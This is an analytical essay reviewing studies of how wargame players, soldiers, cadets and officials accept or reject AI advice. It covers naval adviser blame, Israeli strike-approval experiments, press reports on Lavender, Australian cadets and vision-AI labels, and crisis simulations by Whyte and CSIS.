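| Had rejected the advice | 55% | 56% | 39% |

The worse the result after players followed the advice, the less willing they were to follow it again. For players who had rejected it, a draw encouraged another rejection as much as a win did. Gill and colleagues conclude that players judged the adviser more strictly than they judged themselves.

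Losing after rejecting advice made players more willing to accept it the next time, especially when they could see that the advice would have won. Wargame players rarely learn whether the advice they rejected would have won, so someone who rejects a good plan and loses can blame the dice, the enemy or a subordinate and continue to reject good advice.

### When the opponent anticipates the advice

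Players rejected more advice when their opponent was an algorithm, turning down 61.3% of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice. The adviser and the opponent were copies of the same program, so following the advice could at best make the player as good as the opponent. These rejections are therefore weaker evidence that players underused good advice.

An opponent who knows what the adviser will recommend can exploit a player who usually follows the advice. Suppose the adviser in a game of rock-paper-scissors recommends paper, so the opponent plays scissors. A player who follows the advice 65% of the time, and otherwise picks rock or scissors equally often, will lose 65% of rounds and win only 17.5%. To win at least as often as they lose, the player would have to follow the advice no more than a third of the time.

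Gill and colleagues point out that no algorithm can help against an opponent who plays completely at random, and that people may try to play randomly if they know the other player has an adviser. They did not test whether people do this.

In a wargame, the Red team could run Blue's advisory software from Blue's position to see which plan it recommends. Advice that worked early might then start to fail, and Blue could not easily tell whether Red had predicted the advice or the plans had failed by chance. A designer could make the adviser less predictable by having it choose at random among plans with nearly equal scores. But players might then lose confidence in it, as some did in the restaurant game when injected errors kept changing the recommendation.

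### Two advisers in a naval battle

Blame is harder to assign when there is more than one adviser. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a game about two aircraft carrier groups. They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 26, all video game players aged 18 to 39. Each played six games after two practice games.

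The player had five aircraft to divide between protecting their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One adviser, DefenseAI, recommended how many to send to defend, and another, OffenseAI, recommended how many to send to attack. Each based its recommendation only on its own region of the map. The player received both recommendations once a minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds to answer while the game went on. An aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes after launch, so a player who launched all five early had none left later.

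The screen showed a running score based on the damage to each carrier, but many decisions contributed to it. Half of the players also saw each adviser's confidence. The researchers used fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Scores were generally higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by results could have concluded that the poorly trained ones were better.

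Neither adviser recommended the best strategy. Players scored higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, while DefenseAI favoured sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. OffenseAI favoured attacking early, but the timing of attacks had less effect on the score. Players therefore had more to gain from overruling DefenseAI than from overruling OffenseAI.

After a bad game, players often attacked later in the next one but left their defence unchanged. After a good game, they usually kept the timing of their attacks. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, with players correcting OffenseAI's advice when DefenseAI's advice had done more to cause the defeat.

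### Was the blame deserved?

By the study's own measure, any blame players placed on OffenseAI was mostly undeserved. The evidence that they blamed it is indirect, because Parakh and Feigh inferred it from the players' moves. After each game, the researchers asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but did not analyse the answers.

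Players may instead have held back attackers as a reserve because they thought their defence was too weak, an explanation Parakh and Feigh consider plausible. These players would have roughly identified the problem but chosen a poor remedy. A display showing which adviser was at fault would not help them much, since they would need to know how to defend better.

The order of the games could also explain some of the changes. In one of the two orders, a hard game followed every easy one, so players may have been responding to the current enemy as well as to their last result. The "best" strategy is only the one that was associated with the highest scores in these games. With 26 players, there were at most 130 pairs of consecutive games to compare. The researchers combined players who saw the advisers' confidence with those who did not, so the results do not show whether seeing it made a difference.

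### Showing a track record

An adviser could display how often its past advice was right. Jones and colleagues found that people can use this kind of information when they see each answer as they go along, but did not test an on-screen summary. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested a display of past performance and concluded that it probably led people to rely more on the AI even when the AI was wrong.

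Past accuracy seems to influence trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which a program's stated accuracy, and the accuracy people observed, affected trust much more than its confidence in each prediction. How an adviser is described can have less effect on behaviour. In one case, the public largely ignored whether an aircraft-identification adviser was described as fully tested.

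A useful record would show how few cases it is based on. If an adviser has been right in seven cases out of ten, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The record should also include rejected advice, because otherwise a player who stops following the adviser will never see its record improve. Someone would then have to estimate what the rejected plans would have achieved. If those estimates came from the adviser's own simulation, they would repeat whatever mistakes had produced the advice. These refinements are only proposals.

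### Reviewing past advice between turns

Armed forces hold after-action reviews, in which participants go over what happened and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version for assessing AI programs and found that people who followed it were better at finding faults in a program's reasoning. This is the best evidence for reviewing advice between turns, but it is indirect, because finding a fault does not guarantee a better decision on the next turn, and a player in the middle of a game has less time to look for one.

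Other tools have less evidence behind them. *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* extends the same process to a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The user can examine a whole game, a single decision or an explanation. The paper gives an example but no experiment. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a mission side by side from the human's and the program's points of view. In its example, a person notices that the program is still chopping wood when they already have enough to build a house, and asks a language model what stage of its plan the program had reached.

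In the naval game, a replay could reveal that the defenders launched in the second minute had already expired when the main attack arrived. The player would then have a specific reason to launch defenders later. Parakh and Feigh propose displays that show how each decision contributed to the result, but have not tested them.

### Naming the adviser responsible

Players in the naval game already knew which adviser had made each recommendation, but many still changed the less important part of their strategy. Players can know who made a recommendation without knowing whether it caused the defeat.

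Naming advisers separately might still prevent the "pull-down" effect, in which one adviser's errors damage trust in the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) tested a remedy on 82 students who used a simulated smart home to adjust the lights in four rooms. The system worked perfectly at first but later failed 40% of the time in the living room. Some students heard one voice assistant for the whole house, and others heard a different one for each room.

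With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room assistant. With one voice, they lost trust in the living room lighting but gained trust in the other three rooms, the opposite of a pull-down effect, in which one faulty part lowers trust in the rest. Both groups used the faulty part less, and the number of voices made no significant difference to use, so separate voices affected students' reported trust more than their use of the system.

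The students had an easy task and no time limit. Lopez and colleagues describe harder tasks in which similar measures failed. In one, feedback on each component's performance did not stop an unreliable component from lowering trust in reliable ones. In another, trust in one drone still affected trust in others, even though the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. Experience may help more than labels. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced pilots kept their trust in reliable drones when another drone was unreliable.

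Labels could still help in a system like the Air Force's MASH, where several programs contribute to one plan. During a review, staff could use them to trace a fault to the program that caused it, even if operators kept using the programs in the same way.

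## Do soldiers and officials defer to AI advice when the stakes are high?

In experiments about the use of force, soldiers and officials have usually not deferred to AI. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on information from an AI than from a human analyst, and AI labels on a video feed had no clear effect on when Australian cadets fired. Press reports from Gaza, however, describe operators approving an AI's targets in seconds. Both could be accurate, because a short exercise does not reproduce weeks of fast, tiring work under orders.

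### Strike decisions with a copy of a real system

The most direct test is *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of a real targeting system's screen and functions and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* compared participants' decisions on whether to approve simulated strikes when the intelligence came from an AI and when it came from human analysts. The scenarios also differed in how much collateral damage, or harm to civilians, the strike was likely to cause.

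Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports the results without percentages. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, and the difference was largest when the expected civilian harm was high. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky points out that legal and ethical scholars often assume commanders will rubber-stamp an AI's targets but seldom have evidence for it.

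The paper's abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes a slightly weaker claim about the extra information. It states only that "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion. According to a reader's comment on the same page, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike scenario.

A dislike of machines is not the only possible reason for the larger gap at high civilian harm. An officer who trusts AI intelligence slightly less than human intelligence would produce the same pattern. Suppose a strike is worth 100 points if the target is genuine and nothing if it isn't, and the civilian harm costs the same either way. The officer should approve when

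chance that the target is genuine × 100 > cost of the civilian harm.

If the officer thinks human intelligence is 80% likely to be right and AI intelligence 70%, the two strikes are worth 80 and 70 points. The officer approves both strikes if the expected harm is 30 points, but only the one recommended by human analysts if it is 75. The officer's lower confidence in the AI is the same in both cases, but it changes the decision only when the expected harm is between 70 and 80 points.

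That lower opinion may be reasonable, depending on how accurate the AI is. An officer who has heard that a targeting system makes mistakes may have good grounds for caution. The experiment shows that people treated the two sources differently, but calling this a bias would require knowing that the sources deserved equal trust.

### What it means that the gap closed

The comparison with human analysts also limits what the experiment can show about automation bias. If officers approve 80% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 70% of those that the AI recommends, they look averse to the AI. But they may still be approving 70% of the AI's mistaken targets, which would be automation bias regardless of how often they follow human advice.

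The effect of the source data is just as hard to interpret. In the following invented example, an AI recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are mistakes. Officers approve 60 of them without source data, compared with 70 when the same recommendations come from human analysts. With source data, they approve 70 of the AI's targets too:

| | Genuine targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Total approved | Correct decisions |
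|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source data | 50 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Source data help officers find mistakes | 65 | 5 | 70 | 80 |
| Source data only reassure officers | 52 | 18 | 70 | 54 |

The gap between AI and human sources closes in both of the last two rows, but officers make 20 more correct decisions than before in one and six fewer in the other, where they approve almost every mistaken target. The gap could also close if the source data made officers more doubtful about the human analysts' targets. Shereshevsky does not say which approval rate changed.

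According to the abstract, the explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. That is a good sign, and people can sometimes check explanations that consist of source data. But in many of the experiments with puzzles, car prices and student grades, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. If only the second experiment included source data, as the reader's comment suggests, differences between the two groups of participants could also have contributed to the result.

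The same reader reports that men approved more strikes than women, and that political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more. If that summary is right, approval depends partly on personal characteristics unrelated to the source or quality of the intelligence, and a better display of source data would do little to reduce their influence.

### Reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza

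Press reports about the war in Gaza describe a process much closer to automatic approval. A program called Lavender reportedly gives every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a Hamas militant. Responsible Statecraft, summarising an investigation by +972 Magazine, says that soldiers then enter this information into a second program, which alerts them when an alleged militant returns home.

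*Black Box Warfare* refers to these reports in a passage that another reader quotes on Schneier on Security. It says Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Operators formally had to approve or reject each one, but many reportedly trusted the program so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

These accounts rest heavily on what military sources told journalists. Scholars, including Andersin (2025) in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, have had to rely on them too. "As little as 20 seconds" is the short end of a range, and it does not show how long operators usually took or how often they rejected a recommendation after looking at it.

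Defenders of the Israeli military describe the process differently. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* says that AI tools have not changed the principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. It also lists automation bias among the technical challenges. The principle is compatible with the press reports, since a commander who takes 20 seconds over the final decision has still made it. The important disagreement is about how much checking came before that decision, which the principle doesn't address.

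The experiment also does not show that the reports are wrong, because its participants knew whether their information came from an AI or from people. Senior leaders in Israeli operations apparently did not always know this. According to the NZ Herald, the intelligence reports they received did not indicate whether the information came from human analysts or from AI. Commanders who do not know which targets came from an AI cannot treat those targets more carefully.

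People may also behave more carefully when they know that researchers are studying their decisions. Quick approval doesn't necessarily reflect special trust in AI. If operators also spent 20 seconds on targets recommended by human analysts, the press reports and the experiment could both be accurate, and the problem would be hasty approval in general.

### Volume, time pressure and orders

A participant in a scenario study judges a handful of cases. An officer in a large campaign may face a queue. The table shows what different review times would mean for 37,000 targets, if each officer worked 12-hour shifts without a break:

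| Time spent on each target | Targets reviewed per shift | Shifts needed for 37,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2,160 | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 144 | 257 |
| 30 minutes | 24 | 1,542 |

A former military leader told the NZ Herald that one of the Israeli tools compressed a week's work into 30 minutes. When software speeds up the search for targets that much, checking them becomes the slow part. Reviewing each target for 30 minutes would occupy 50 officers for about a month. An army that wants to use all the targets quickly therefore has to assign many more reviewers or shorten the reviews, and officers who are sceptical of the AI will be under the same pressure as those who trust it.

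Georgia Tech (2026), citing The Washington Post, says that the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 attack on Iran, thanks in part to AI. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but it doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people can check targets in parallel and planners may have prepared some of them long before the attack. To know how carefully people reviewed the targets, one would need the number of reviewers and the time each of them spent.

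The number of recommendations can also matter more than the share that officers accept. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that identifies 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose officers approve 90% of the first group and, being far more sceptical of the AI, only 20% of the second. They would still approve 90 targets from the human-led process and 3,650 from the AI, about 40 times as many.

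This calculation supports an argument that Shereshevsky makes with Yuval Shany, which he presents as theoretical rather than experimental. The law of war permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not require it, and one reason they have held back is that they could not find and strike everything. AI removes much of that limit. He and Shany consider, as one response, a presumption that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Such a rule would restrain officers whether or not they trusted the AI.

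Time pressure probably makes people rely more on advice. The pathologists who made estimates from images with AI help gave the AI's figure slightly more weight when they were short of time. The effect of fatigue is harder to predict. Tired people tend to take the easier option, so the effect may depend on how the form is designed. Fatigue should raise the acceptance rate if an officer can approve with one click but must write a justification to refuse, and lower it if approval is what requires the written justification.

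When soldiers are following orders, a high acceptance rate may not mean that they trust the AI. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, +972 Magazine's investigation attributed the civilian harm in Gaza to AI combined with lax rules of engagement. If, for example, a headquarters decided that anyone with a score above 80 was a legitimate target, a soldier who approved everyone above 80 would be carrying out that policy and might have no opinion of the program. A study in which each participant decides freely measures individual judgement, so it can't show what the same people would do if a commander had set the threshold and asked for more targets by evening.

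Participants could be more willing to approve a strike in a simulation because a mistake kills no one. They could also be more willing to refuse one, because refusing doesn't endanger their own side's soldiers, as it might in a real battle. The exact approval rates from an experiment are therefore a poor guide to real operations. The finding that information about sources changes decisions is more likely to carry over, at least where officers see that information and have time to read it.

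### Australian cadets and AI labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a simulation with 81 cadets and trainee officers recruited at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon and had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, and in each clip a stranger appeared and eventually produced an object. The cadets could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

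In one series of clips, the stranger held a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels, and some had none. The researchers added the labels to imitate vision AI, software that draws a box around an object and names it. The labels did not recommend firing or holding fire, so the study tested the effect of information from an AI rather than a recommended action.

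The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. The labels still had no statistically significant effect. Across all the clips, the share of correct decisions was:

| | Correct label | Incorrect label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
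| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

The report attributes these figures to the series with the camera, but their average exactly matches the results for both series combined. With blurred footage, cadets did best when the labels were wrong, which is almost certainly due to chance. Each figure for blurred footage comes from only about 108 decisions, so a real effect of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected, as could an effect of roughly eight points with clear footage.

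The cadets did need help, because the camera had an unusual shape and many of them mistook it for a weapon. When the footage was clear, the person wore military clothes and the label was incorrect, cadets in the researchers' statistical model made the right decision 94% of the time if the object was a rifle but only 32% if it was a camera. With blurred footage and the same clothes and label, the figure for the camera fell to 20%.

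Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. They read their results for clear footage as showing that cadets were correct 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. About half the clips contained a threat, so those rates would give an overall average of about 82%, but the actual average was 77.6%. The figures match that average if 96.1% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 68.9% the share of shots that were correct.

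On that reading, cadets fired in about 68% of the clips. They shot roughly four in ten of the people who posed no threat and almost never failed to fire at a real threat. That would mean they were too quick to shoot, and a correct "camera" label could have prevented many of their mistakes if they had believed it.

The cadets had good reason not to defer to the AI. The researchers designed the experiment to show incorrect labels as often as correct ones, so a cadet could learn nothing from a label about whether the object was a weapon. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the researchers had warned cadets that labels could be wrong. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. Ignoring an adviser that is right half the time on a question with two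 answers is appropriate reliance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how cadets would treat a system that was right 95% of the time.

With blurred footage, 38% of the cadets said that correct labels had helped their decisions, and 45% said that incorrect labels had harmed them, but neither kind of label had a detectable effect on how often the cadets were right. The cadets were also very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. This confidence may have given them little reason to consult the labels.

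The researchers recognise that the task lacked urgency. Some cadets complained that the clips were too slow. The session, including a questionnaire, took about 20 minutes, which was too short to cause serious fatigue. The researchers suggest longer sessions, several moving people on screen, higher stakes and a system that is right 80% of the time. They also mention that news from Ukraine and Gaza may have influenced cadets' views of vision AI before they began.

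Dobos and colleagues conclude that both the hopes and the fears about such tools assume people will pay attention to the tools' advice, which may not be true. Their warning is fair for simple situations in which soldiers can see for themselves. The West Point cadets, who followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, could also examine the aircraft directly. A commander judging a target from a file can't see it directly and may depend on the AI much more.

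### An AI that assists and an AI that decides

In a political crisis, officials often have to judge what another government intends, which nobody can observe directly. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University studied such decisions in two large simulations with military and policy professionals, reported in "Bolts from the blue". According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches, participants managed a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, or with an AI that had authority to make decisions itself.

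Participants who had the AI as a tactical aid behaved much like people in a traditional crisis. When the AI was in charge of several aspects of the response, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. Whyte attributes this to a combination of doubts about what the technology can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. He therefore does not expect familiarity with AI to remove the problem.

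Only the second condition resembles working with an AI adviser. Participants behaved as usual in that condition, which could mean that they used the advice sensibly, ignored it, or received advice that matched what they would have done anyway. The summary does not report how often they accepted the advice. In the third condition, participants no longer had the final say on everything, so their hesitation is not a refusal of advice.

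Whether asking for more intelligence is a good decision depends on the situation. Spending another hour checking may be the best choice before a strike that could start a war, but it could be disastrous if missiles are already in the air. To judge whether hesitation improved the outcome, a researcher would have to know how useful the extra intelligence was and what harm the delay caused.

*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports two experiments on how decision-makers judge information from AI in cyber conflict. Technical experts were better at assessing how useful and credible the information was. But when participants believed a human was involved in producing it, this advantage shrank and participants became willing to act on less information.

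Systems that rely on human approval as a safeguard have a problem if reviewers relax because a colleague has already checked. Imagine two officers who check an AI's targets one after the other. If each catches half of the mistaken targets that reach them, 25% of the mistakes get through. If the second officer relaxes and catches only 10%, 45% get through. The second officer is then deferring to the first officer's review, which may have lasted 20 seconds, rather than to the AI.

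Officials also make crisis decisions in meetings, where they may hesitate to disagree. Experts who spoke to the Carnegie Endowment (2024) feared that an AI could encourage groupthink if people had too much confidence in it. One compared its presence at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. This is informed opinion rather than an experimental result, but individual scenarios miss this risk because an official who doubts the AI in private might stay silent when everyone else accepts its advice.

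Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what shapes US officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions, using a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions that vary in several respects at once. Technical, operational and oversight considerations all affected the officers' answers. The results can help a designer learn which safeguards officers want, but they don't show whether officers would defer to the AI's advice. Whyte's 2023 experiments suggest that an officer who says human oversight makes an AI trustworthy may still check its advice less when oversight exists.

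### When the AI is the threat

Another of Whyte's simulations produced similar behaviour, but its AI belonged to the attackers and did not advise the participants. According to the VCU Wilder School, almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals responded to a foreign government's interference in an election. One group faced human hackers, a second faced hackers with some help from AI, and a third was told that a "strategic" AI program had organised the attack.

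The third group tended to doubt their training, hesitate and ask for more intelligence. The other two groups generally responded as they had learned to. Experience and education affected how people handled the AI-assisted attack, but not how they handled the AI-directed one.

An exception was a small group of participants who believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession. They responded recklessly to the AI-directed attack, taking risks that contradicted their training. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) argues that seeing AI as one all-powerful thing leads people to overlook differences between particular systems. Whyte's abstract describes participants from across the United States, but the university says they also came from Germany, Britain and Slovenia, so the article may analyse only the American part of the sample.

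None of these participants received recommendations from an AI, so the simulation does not show that officials distrust AI advisers. Caution about an unfamiliar enemy is different from caution about one's own software. But beliefs about AI in general clearly influenced how some professionals behaved in a crisis, and could plausibly affect how they treat AI advice. Someone who expects AI to replace human experts might accept too much of that advice. Whyte's result for an AI attack is a reason to test this possibility, but does not establish it.

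### When the rival has the AI

A crisis game by CSIS, a Washington think tank, is even further from a test of AI advice, because it gave players no adviser. It varied only what they knew about a rival country's AI capabilities. One group received an estimate of those capabilities, and for the other they were unknown. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the result as showing that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, but the game did not compare different levels.

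The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, took part in two exercises in early 2023. They acted for Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The organisers scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Responses at the third of six levels of intensity made up 36% of their choices and 60% of the other group's. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded.

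In the second round, Purple fired missiles at Orange's bases and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked airfields, ports, satellites and early-warning radars. The groups did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to hit, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the third round, players who did not know about Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. They argued that a forceful response would stop the crisis from getting worse. CSIS interprets their choice as an attempt to make up for what they did not know.

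The evidence for this difference is weak. CSIS reports six main comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. Players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so one persuasive person could have changed several players' answers. CSIS calls for more players, more non-Americans, and versions in which the rival has no AI or more AI than the players' side.

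If the result holds, an AI adviser could influence a crisis through its description of the other side's software, even if it recommended no action. A mistaken estimate stated with confidence might make players too relaxed, while a report that nothing was known might lead them to strike harder. If the adviser were a language model that also recommended actions, its own tendency to escalate, which Lamparth and colleagues compared with that of human experts, would also influence players. The CSIS game cannot separate these effects because its players had to decide without an AI adviser.
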